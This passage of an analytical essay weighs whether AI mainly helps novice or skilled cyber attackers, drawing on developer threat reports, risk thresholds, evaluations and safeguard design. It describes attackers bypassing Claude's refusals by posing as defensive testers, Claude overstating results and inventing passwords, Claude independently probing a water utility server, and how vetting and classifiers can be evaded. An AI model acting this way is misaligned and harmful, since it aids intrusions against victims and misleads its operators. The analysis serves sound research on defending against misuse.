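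The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first half of the year to about 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are turning to riskier uses of AI, though they acknowledge better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection probably explains some of the rise, but detection would have had to improve a lot to explain all of it. There were about 0.50 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and about 1.28 in the second. If the mix of attackers had stayed the same, riskier accounts would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk ones. Anthropic was improving its detection of cyber misuse during the second half, after it discovered an espionage campaign in September 2025, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise this explains.

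Risk scores jumped, but the kinds of work that accounts gave to AI changed less. Observations of attackers looking for user accounts inside a network they had already entered rose by 8.9%, while observations of phishing fell by 8.6%. These shifts are consistent with attackers using AI later in the attack chain.

Most accounts still used AI to prepare, and 560 of the 832 (67%) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (spreading from machine to machine inside a network). Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique.

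The small number counts against the argument about capacity. If skilled crews were mainly using AI to save the hours they spend inside a victim's network, more than one account in 15 would probably have used it there. Until March 2026, the people behind most of the banned accounts seem to have used AI for work that probably wasn't what limited them, at least if they resembled ransomware affiliates, who can rent their malware.

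### Skill and risk

Guru and colleagues also asked whether more skilled users were riskier. Their risk score included an estimate of each person's technical skill, so they removed that estimate and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. Leaving skill out also hardly changed the ranking of accounts, and the top six stayed in the same order.

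Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), adds that the least skilled people used AI for about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled for about 20. It concludes that AI can now do work inside a compromised network for people who couldn't have done it themselves.

The low correlation between skill and risk is some evidence for novice uplift, but it could have other causes. The study included only accounts with plenty of detail about malicious activity, which probably removed many unskilled people who asked a few questions and gave up. Including them would probably have made the correlation look stronger. Skill is also hard to judge from requests, because an expert who wants to save time and a beginner who doesn't know how to start may ask for the same program. And there is no comparable figure from before AI,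 so the study can't show that the correlation used to be stronger.

Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers. Orchestration here means how far an attacker has agents run the attack and link its stages. Their main example is the espionage campaign of September 2025, which received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

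The conclusion may be right, but it rests mostly on that one campaign. ATT&CK has no code for running an attack through agents, so the researchers couldn't count orchestration across the 832 accounts as they did techniques. The type of software didn't help identify it either, because 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, and their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of accounts that used other tools.

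### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims.

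The group had built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into small jobs, gave them to separate agents and kept track of the results. The operators chose the targets and got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security company. Agents studied several targets at once, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and, after a break-in, searched databases and sorted what they found by intelligence value. People decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and what to take. The agents kept detailed notes, so one operator could pick up where another had stopped. Anthropic believes the group later passed its access to other teams.

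The best-known figure from the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of what Anthropic calls "tactical" work, meaning the technical steps of the intrusions. Anthropic estimated this from the pace of activity and the number and patterns of requests. It also puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", as if the two percentages had the same base. But total effort would normally include building the software, choosing whom to spy on and using the stolen information, and some of that work probably took place outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

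The report gives timings for two examples. In one, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In the other, the agents spent two to six hours extracting data, and an operator worked for five to 20 minutes. People therefore supplied roughly 1% to 14% of the combined time in these examples.

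Even these figures don't show how much labour the group saved, because they measure the agent's time, and a person might have needed several days for the same work. If approvals took ten to 30 minutes, as the slower cases imply, one operator could supervise many targets a day, but approvals weren't the operators' only work. Someone also had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic doesn't say how long this checking took.

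Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the case because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. The account therefore depends on Anthropic's own logs.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaign is the clearest published example of capacity uplift. The group was professional and well funded, used mostly freely available security tools, and put its own development work into connecting those tools to the model. Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out similar attacks, but this was a prediction that the campaign did not test.

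### One operator and the Mexican government

A few weeks after Anthropic published its report, someone began breaking into Mexican government networks with Claude's help. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's conversations with Claude among materials he had left exposed online. Check Point Research describes him as a single operator who compromised nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026.

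According to Gambit's account in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, voter records and government employees' login details. Gambit didn't think the attacker worked for a foreign government. It wasn't clear what he did with the data, if anything.

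Claude refused some of the requests as suspicious, but the attacker eventually got around the refusals. Anthropic confirmed that he had, said Claude continued to refuse some requests during the attacks, and banned the accounts.

Other details are in dispute. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. Gambit said the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, while OpenAI said its tools had refused his attempts to break its rules. Both accounts could be true if he also made requests that looked harmless. Check Point Research, for instance, says he used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data, which can look like ordinary office work.

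The logs contain 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. If he spent two to five minutes on each prompt, which is a guess, the prompts took him 36 to 91 hours, or about one to two working weeks. That leaves out any work he did away from Claude, but even several times as many hours would be little for one person attacking nine agencies.

It is much less clear how skilled he was. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, examines his attack on a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos studied more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly malicious scripts written by AI, and found no sign that he knew anything meaningful about industrial systems or had set out to attack them. Claude identified on its own that one server was probably a route to the equipment that runs the water supply, assessed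 it as a valuable target and tried unsuccessfully to get in.

The model supplied knowledge about industrial systems that the attacker lacked, which is novice uplift, but it didn't get him into them. In the ordinary office network, it mostly saved him time. Dragos found that the attack relied on publicly known techniques and that AI had cut tool development from days or weeks to hours. According to Gambit, the attacker also asked ChatGPT how to move through networks and which passwords he needed for each system. A beginner would ask such questions, but so might an experienced intruder in an unfamiliar network.

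He also asked Claude where else he could find government identities, and Gambit's chief strategy officer took this as a sign that some of the attacks were opportunistic. If so, the model helped choose targets, which people did in the Chinese campaign.

### Attackers who lacked skill

Some cases do involve people who seem to have known little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to produce ransomware and sold it to others. Earlier suppliers needed to be competent programmers, so he had gained a new ability. But affiliates could already rent ransomware, so he may have added more to the competition among suppliers than to the number of attacks.

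In July 2026, the security company Sysdig documented JadePuffer, which News Anyway reports researchers believe was the first ransomware campaign that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agent broke in through a known flaw, attacked the victim's databases and retried steps that failed. But the operator hadn't kept the keys needed to unlock the data and had provided no address for a bitcoin payment. Another security company, Expel, took these gaps as a sign that the operator was unskilled.

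If Expel is right, AI enabled this person to carry out the technical part of the attack but not to collect any money. Herley's point that making money is often harder than breaking in would then also apply to beginners with agents. The victim still loses data that nobody can unlock, whether or not anyone profits. The operator may instead have wanted to destroy data and never intended to collect a ransom.

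In late 2025, Google found HONESTCUE, malware that used Google's Gemini model to write part of its own code while running. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes it to one person or a small group with limited technical sophistication, who were probably still testing the idea.

### What established groups do with AI

Most of that February report concerns government-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, who are already skilled. They used Gemini to write and fix code, research their targets and compose phishing messages in other languages. One Chinese group used it several days a week. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw gains in productivity but no "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat. Experienced attackers were doing the same things faster, a mild form of capacity uplift.

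Three months later, in the May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit let attackers get past two-factor authentication, but only if they already had a valid password. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the exploit first. Google inferred that a model had helped because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, but it didn't think the model was Gemini.

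These criminals weren't beginners, but the model may still have done something they couldn't do. Or it may only have saved them time, and the code isn't enough to tell which.

The case of a North Korean group in the same report is easier to interpret. The group sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google says this work would be impractical to manage without AI. Google nonetheless says both that the models are "expert-level force multipliers" and that they lower the barrier to developing sophisticated exploits.

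### Multiplying experts or raising beginners

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, mostly emphasizes beginners. Sherrod DeGrippo, head of threat intelligence at Unit 42, its research and consulting arm, said at a briefing that politically or socially motivated groups now have the same tools and sophistication as state-sponsored ones. According to News Anyway, she expects more low-skilled attackers, including people with a grudge against a former employer.

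Unit 42's measurements mostly concern skilled people. Its own penetration testers used AI for three weeks and completed what it considers one to two years of work, which would make them about 17 to 35 times as productive. It also found that AI could discover a weakness, exploit it, gain wider permissions and steal data within ten hours, a job that would take a professional team about two weeks. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show that a disgruntled former employee could get the same results with AI.

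Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, makes a similar claim about beginners with more evidence. Anthropic argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state groups and individuals, so investigators can no longer tell who was behind an attack from its sophistication. It defines uplift by speed, scale and depth, the first two of which describe capacity uplift.

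The table sets its main cyber cases beside the earlier ones.

| Attacker | Signs of earlier skill | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state group, 2025 | Professional and well funded | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Operator linked to Russian espionage | Tradecraft that matches a known state group | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Computing students, one with an internship at a security company | About 50 organisations targeted, at least three breached |
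| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang | Experienced criminals with their own tools | Data from about 200 customers of one breached software company |
| Operator in Mexico | Unclear | Nine agencies |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Unclear | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached |
| JadePuffer's operator | Probably unskilled | No working way to collect a ransom |

Nobody in the table is clearly a beginner who succeeded on a large scale. The hacktivist comes closest. Working alone, he got into a third of the organisations he targeted and built a database of tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data that people could search by name for supporters of a political movement. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into a serious threat, but it doesn't establish what he could do before he had AI. He might already have been a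 competent programmer.

The students are a better example of the middle group, with some training but little experience. Their agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic observes that cyber operations used to depend on the supply of working exploits and of people who could use them. The agents eased the shortage of exploits while the students were away. The shortage of people who could use them seems to have persisted, because the group ran automated searches against organisations in many countries but did its hands-on intrusions only in China.

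The affiliates of ShinyHunters best fit the description of capacity-limited attackers. After one break-in at a software company, they collected login tokens for more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic writes that operators like these often didn't understand the networks they were in and let the model work out the details. This makes them look a little like novices, though they knew how to choose victims, sell data and demand payment.

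It also shows why the two readings are hard to tell apart in these records. A criminal who no longer needs to understand each victim's network needs less knowledge and also saves the time it would take to learn the network. Anthropic's explanation is that agents lower both the skill and the labour that each campaign requires. People still choose most of the targets, review the results and turn them into money.

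Anthropic adds that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. This complicates the idea that orchestration distinguishes dangerous attackers from others.

### Who gets caught

Anthropic's records have the same gap as Google's catalogue of 12,000 attempts, since each developer sees only its own users. When an attacker switches between companies' models, as the operator in Mexico did, each company's logs show only part of the activity. Stolen access makes this worse. The hacktivist used other customers' stolen credentials for a month, which mixed his activity with theirs. One person can also use many accounts, so there may be fewer attackers than the 832 accounts suggest.

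Case reports may include a disproportionate number of careless attackers, who are more likely to be beginners. Check Point Research reports that every operation in its digest was discovered through the attackers' own mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. An attacker who protects his own servers and avoids commercial models would escape both kinds of discovery, and experienced attackers are probably better at this.

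Google's reports, by contrast, tend to show skilled attackers becoming more productive. This isn't surprising, because the reports, like Google's earlier catalogue, draw heavily on groups that Google already tracks. In its September report, Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. A striking campaign by one person is the sort of case Anthropic would include, whether or not there are many like it.

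There is also less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2026 includes results from the study of banned accounts, for which Anthropic supplied 11 months of data. Where the two agree on how attackers use AI, Verizon may therefore only be repeating Anthropic. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the September report's claim about small attackers and adds no new cases.

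Several of the sources also have something to sell. Gambit published its findings about Mexico on the day it announced $61 million in funding. In September 2026, Palo Alto Networks launched a subscription service that uses AI to find weaknesses in customers' systems, and a warning that anyone can now attack like a state helps sell it. Anthropic sells its models to defenders, so a report that attackers find Claude useful is partly an advertisement for Claude's abilities. But Anthropic has less reason to invent such cases than to overstate what they mean, because it is embarrassing to admit that criminals used its product to rob governments.

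Dragos also sells protection to the operators of water and power systems, so it had a commercial reason to make the Monterrey attack sound frightening. Instead it warned against hype about autonomous attacks on infrastructure and wrote that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems. That makes its account more credible, although it covers only one intrusion by one attacker of unknown skill.

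## What developers' risk thresholds and tests look for

AI developers have to set their capability thresholds before anyone settles which attackers gain most from AI. Several of the largest developers distinguish cyber misuse from biological misuse, and their cyber thresholds don't concern novices.

### The wording in biology and in cyber

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical levels for each kind of misuse. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

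OpenAI rates a model High in cyber if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting, automatically, flaws that attackers can use. OpenAI doesn't specify the attacker's skill. The danger it describes is more of the attacks that already happen, which is close to the definition of capacity uplift.

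Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also treat cyber and biological misuse differently.

| Company | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Helps novices create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks |
| Google (uplift level 1) | Helps attackers with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
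| Anthropic (known weapons) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and use them | None |

Google's biological threshold concerns attackers' resources rather than their skill. An unemployed virologist, for example, has few resources but a lot of skill. Google's cyber threshold doesn't describe the attacker. It is based on expected harm, so a model could cross it by helping a crew make many more attacks, even if the success rate stayed the same.

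Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. It has no threshold for cyber operations, which were on the company's watch list in 2024. Anthropic assesses cyber risks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic says that framework sorts models into tiers for cyber offence as well as for biological and other threats, and that the policy remains its voluntary account of best practice.

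Anthropic also seems to consider more than expertise when it judges cyber misuse. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July 2026. The scale counts how much expertise, time or resources a jailbreak saves an attacker, so it would give weight to help that only made an expert faster.

### Companies that do have unskilled attackers in mind

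Other companies do write the attacker's skill into their cyber thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the thresholds of six member firms. Microsoft's High level requires that a model meaningfully help an attacker of low to medium skill, for example by finding previously unknown flaws or writing complex malware. Its Critical level covers both low-skilled attackers who become able to find and exploit major flaws and well-resourced experts who develop new ways to attack well-defended targets.

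Amazon's threshold is closest to the biological wording. It concerns a model that enables a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. That person knows more about hacking than Anthropic's science graduate knows about viruses, but in both cases the model supplies the missing expertise.

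Meta's thresholds describe outcomes without specifying who causes them. One such outcome is widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale fraud and scams. Herley's scammers would be well placed to cause such damage if AI held their conversations for them.

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that frameworks mostly focus on models lowering barriers for low-skilled attackers, but its own table only modestly supports this. Of the six firms, only Microsoft and Amazon specify how skilled the attacker is. The other four describe what the model can do or what damage could follow. The Forum may have also relied on its discussions with the firms, which could reveal a focus on novices that their published wording doesn't show.

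OpenAI, Google and Meta don't base their cyber thresholds on novices, but Microsoft does, at least in part. Anthropic avoids that mistake in its main policy by having no cyber threshold, so the policy also doesn't define how much cyber uplift would call for stronger safeguards.

### How a threshold about scale can still miss a crew

A threshold that addresses the scale of attacks can still be reached only after AI has made a ransomware crew much more capable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the High cyber level has this problem because it requires "automating", while AI might hugely increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work.

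By Amdahl's law, AI that did 80% of the work could let an operator handle up to five times as many intrusions without automating any attack from end to end. OpenAI writes that a model can remove bottlenecks "including by" automation, which allows a broader reading. But both of its examples are forms of automation, and staff deciding whether a model is High would probably be guided by them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document for regulators, sets clearer cyber thresholds, in three tiers. The middle tier covers substantial help to "small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to scaling, and the crew fits that description well. The lowest tier includes material technical help to active operations that use known methods, such as a coordinated campaign against several organisations. Much of what attackers did with AI in 2025 and early 2026 involved known methods and several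 victims, so a model that helped only in that way might stay in the lowest tier.

OpenAI is even less concerned about experts in biology. Its lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes models that give experts minor help or lower barriers for them, and its middle tier covers models that help novices. Help for experts counts again only in the top tier, which covers models that enable them to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

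Several cyber thresholds also mention well-defended targets. Meta's first level requires a model to break into a company that follows best practice, with every update installed and two-factor authentication in use. The UK survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that many companies don't do this, and ransomware crews can choose to attack those companies. A model might therefore help a crew attack many more badly protected firms long before it could break into a well-protected one.

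The companies have reason to set the bar high, because these policies are about extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $68 billion a year in extra cyber harm would fall short of the economic threshold in one year but would reach $204 billion in three. OpenAI doesn't say over what period to count the damage.

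OpenAI also tracks a risk only if its harm would be new, and it counts a harm as new if nobody could previously have caused it at that scale or cost. That can include capacity uplift. But the harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which describes a pandemic much better than a year of additional ransomware. OpenAI still tracks cyber risk, partly because of the danger to critical systems.

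### What a challenge score reveals

Even with a well-worded threshold, a developer needs tests that show when a model has crossed it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a model does five things much better than other available resources: plan attacks, find unknown flaws, write complex malware, spread through a system, and carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target. These tests all concern what the model can do, and none measures how many targets one person could handle with it.

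Capture-the-flag challenges are the most common of these tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High level.

How much capacity an operator gains at each of these scores depends on what she does when the model fails. Suppose each challenge takes her two hours by hand, checking the model's work takes ten minutes, and she does the failed challenges herself. At 27% she needs 98 minutes per challenge on average, which makes her 1.2 times as fast as without AI. At 76% she needs 39 minutes and is 3.1 times as fast. At 100% she would need only ten minutes and be 12 times as fast, so the last 24 points would speed her up more than the first 76.

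An attacker who abandons failed attempts and tries another target gains more speed. She spends ten minutes on each attempt, so at a 27% success rate she averages one success every 37 minutes, more than three times as fast as without AI. At 76% she averages one every 13 minutes, about nine times as fast. The same 27% score could therefore mean that AI makes an operator 1.2 times as fast or 3.2 times as fast, depending on what the operator does after a failure.

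Challenge scores also have problems that affect any use of them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models may have seen published solutions in training, and that scores are hard to compare between companies because developers give their models different tools. It also notes that a model in a challenge has a clear goal, while a real attacker often doesn't.

### What a trial or a simulated network adds

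Unlike most of the other tests, controlled trials include a person, but trials like RAND's don't show how many attacks that person could supervise at once.

A cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, is a more realistic test than a set of separate challenges because the model has to connect the stages of an intrusion and recover from its own mistakes. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A later saved version of the model finished in 6 of 10, which is the figure Anterola and colleagues use.

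If each attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need an average of 3.3 attempts per success at the lower rate and 1.7 at the higher one, which would halve the cost per success. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The evidence that a model can finish at all is much stronger, since both versions did so several times.

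Simulated networks usually have no defenders, which probably affects estimates of capacity more than estimates of ability. Without defenders, an agent can fail twice and succeed on its third attempt. A real company might notice the first failure and lock the agent out, forcing the attacker to move on to another victim.

The AI Security Institute also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete and how quickly that length doubles. Researchers usually define a task's length as the time a skilled person would need for it, so this is the published measure closest to the labour a crew could save. Suppose an intrusion involves 100 hours of work and a model can do eight-hour pieces of it. The operator has to hand over 13 pieces, and if each takes her half an hour to set up and check, she spends 6.5 hours on the intrusion. If the length doubled every six months, after a year the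 model could do 32-hour pieces, and she would spend two hours handing over four of them.

Those numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the model finishes every piece. Researchers normally report the task length at which a model succeeds some fixed share of the time, so an operator would have to deal with the failures too. Still, a short doubling time is a reason to worry about capacity as well as ability, since each doubling roughly halves the number of times a crew has to step in.

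### Measuring capacity directly

Three quantities would say more about capacity than any of these scores: the human hours each intrusion takes, the cost of each success, and how many attacks a crew can run at once. They fit together in a simple formula:

successes per operator per week = p × the smaller of H ÷ h and R

p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, H is the number of hours the operator works in a week, h is the number of hours she spends on each attempt, and R is the most attempts she can run in a week with her computing power, accounts and money.

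Two models that each succeed in half of their attempts can differ in how much of the operator's attention they need. If one needs two hours per attempt and the other needs 20, an operator working a 40-hour week can make 20 attempts with the first and expect ten successes, but can make only two attempts with the second and expect one. A test that reported only success rates would score the models equally.

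If the attacker could afford only eight attempts a week, the first model would give her four successes. A cheaper model would help her, as would one that let her run more attacks at once, but a model that only needed less of her time would not.

Cost per success combines labour and computing. If the operator's time is worth $60 an hour and each attempt uses $80 of computing, an attempt with the first model costs $200 and each success costs $400. With the second model, an attempt costs $1,280 and a success $2,560. Herley's work suggests that cost per success also helps determine which victims are worth attacking. Attacking a victim who would pay $1,000 is profitable with the first model but loses money with the second.

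A developer could collect most of these figures from tests it already runs. It would have to record each time a person stepped in and for how long, total the computing bill including failed attempts, and check whether the success rate held when one operator supervised several networks. The Frontier Model Forum already advises firms to study how attackers could use AI to cut the labour or cost of attacks when deciding which threats matter, but its list of tests doesn't include a way to measure those reductions.

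The figures would still be estimates, because a researcher supervising agents differs from a criminal with a month's practice, and the operator's hours depend heavily on the software around the model. The Chinese espionage group, for example, built its own system to divide the work among agents.

### When the agent finishes alone

An agent that needs only a goal would carry out roughly the same intrusion for a beginner as for an expert, so it would provide novice uplift to the beginner and capacity uplift to the expert.

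A test in which an agent takes over a network without help can't show whether the model helps novices or experts more, but it is evidence of danger from both. The Frontier Model Forum justifies a threshold for autonomous attacks partly on the grounds that autonomous systems could attack many targets continuously, whereas operators' expertise and availability limit human-assisted attacks. A developer that uses this threshold doesn't need to decide whether the user is a novice.

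Some difference between novices and experts remains, because someone still has to turn the intrusion into money, which JadePuffer's operator apparently failed to do. Experts would also know when to discard an agent's plan. But if an agent raised the novices' success rate in the earlier example from 0.001 to 0.3, the same as the crews', skill at breaking in would no longer matter. The number of attempts each group made and the value of each success would then decide which group did more harm.

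### Astra and the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets from "only a high level desired goal". The threshold does not specify how skilled the person who sets the goal must be.

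On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level and limited access to the model's full cyber abilities.

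Saying that an ability can't be ruled out is a weaker claim than saying it has been demonstrated. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold out of caution, without direct evidence that they had crossed it. The August wording about Astra was cautious in this way, and the September rating went further.

The rating's meaning may also change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened safeguards. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. No newer version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the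 wording about bottlenecks and scaling when it revises the High level.

For OpenAI's newest models, the argument over where to put the High threshold matters less than it did in 2025, because they have passed it. But the High rating doesn't show how much Astra would add to a crew's output. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI didn't give a score, a cost per successful attack or an estimate of how much human attention an attack would need.

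## How safeguards built to stop novices work against skilled attackers

A developer that has rated a model as dangerous has to stop people from misusing it. Anthropic designed its four layers of safeguards in 2024 mainly with biological and similar weapons in mind, and now uses much the same methods against cyber misuse.

Each layer works best under certain conditions, and costs a novice and a skilled crew different things.

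| Layer | Works best when | Cost to a novice | Cost to a skilled crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Few honest people need the ability | Usually shuts her out | Has to pass vetting or use another model |
| Real-time classifiers | Dangerous content is narrow and easy to recognise | Loses knowledge she can't supply | Does some steps by hand |
| Later monitoring | Harm takes longer than detection | Loses her account, perhaps after getting her answer | Loses the labour the account supplied |
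| Rapid response | Attackers rely on the same few jailbreaks | Loses a trick she may not be able to replace | Loses time |

### Deciding who gets access

Under Anthropic's plan, most people would get the standard safeguards, and partners could apply for looser ones. Anthropic would judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. This approach suits biology, because few people have a good reason to ask for help with a dangerous pathogen. Most of them work for a university, company or government laboratory that can confirm the reason, and a novice acting alone has no such employer.

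Many more people have a good reason to attack computers than to work with dangerous pathogens. They include penetration testers and programmers who check their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the company's vetting scheme, gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request whose wording doesn't reveal its purpose.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply for it by proving their identity, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each. The highest tier is for teams of up to 25 that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. In every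 tier, Anthropic bans extortion and the mass destruction of data and keeps its biology safeguards in place.

To qualify for Anthropic's middle tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. Certificates show skill, so they exclude novices but may not exclude professional criminals. Applicants must also give Anthropic a registered business and a verified identity, which does more against criminals because the company could pass those details to the police. That should deter a crew that fears arrest, but it would matter less to one whose government protects it.

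A skilled attacker might also steal an approved customer's access. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a campaign Amazon detected in which attackers stole access to AI models and used it to search for more. To help keep unvetted people from using approved customers' access, Anthropic makes customers in its programme replace certain access keys at least every seven days, and since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual users of its equivalent programme to have hardware security keys.

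OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue removes some safeguards from general models for defensive work, and Red gives access to models trained for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains. With Blue access it completed 2.0%, while the specialised model behind Red completed 95.0%.

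Blue access removes the classifiers, so the model's trained refusals must have done nearly all the blocking on these requests. By these figures, an attacker with Red access would meet very few refusals, so much depends on vetting.

Each company has first released its most capable models to a small group of users. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and Guru and colleagues describe the associated Project Glasswing as a way to study the model's offensive abilities so that Anthropic can design safeguards before releasing it to the public. A personal blog, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), reports that by June the group included 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and some outsiders had gained access to the restricted model without permission.

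eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced cyber tasks, including proof-of-concept exploits (code that shows a flaw is real). Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name.

### Blocking requests as they arrive

A classifier has to detect harm from the text it is given, which is easiest when the dangerous content is narrow, as when a novice asks how to grow a dangerous virus. In cyber, the boundary between harmful and honest requests is much less clear, so mistakes are common. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests come from attackers, and a classifier catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of honest requests, that adds about 2,000 false flags, and only about one flag in 23 is correct. If narrower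 dangerous content reduced that error rate to 0.1%, nearly half of the flags would be correct. These numbers are invented, but they show why stricter blocking is more practical in biology.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that cybersecurity touches almost every field, so the company can't rely only on restricting knowledge or only on vetting users.

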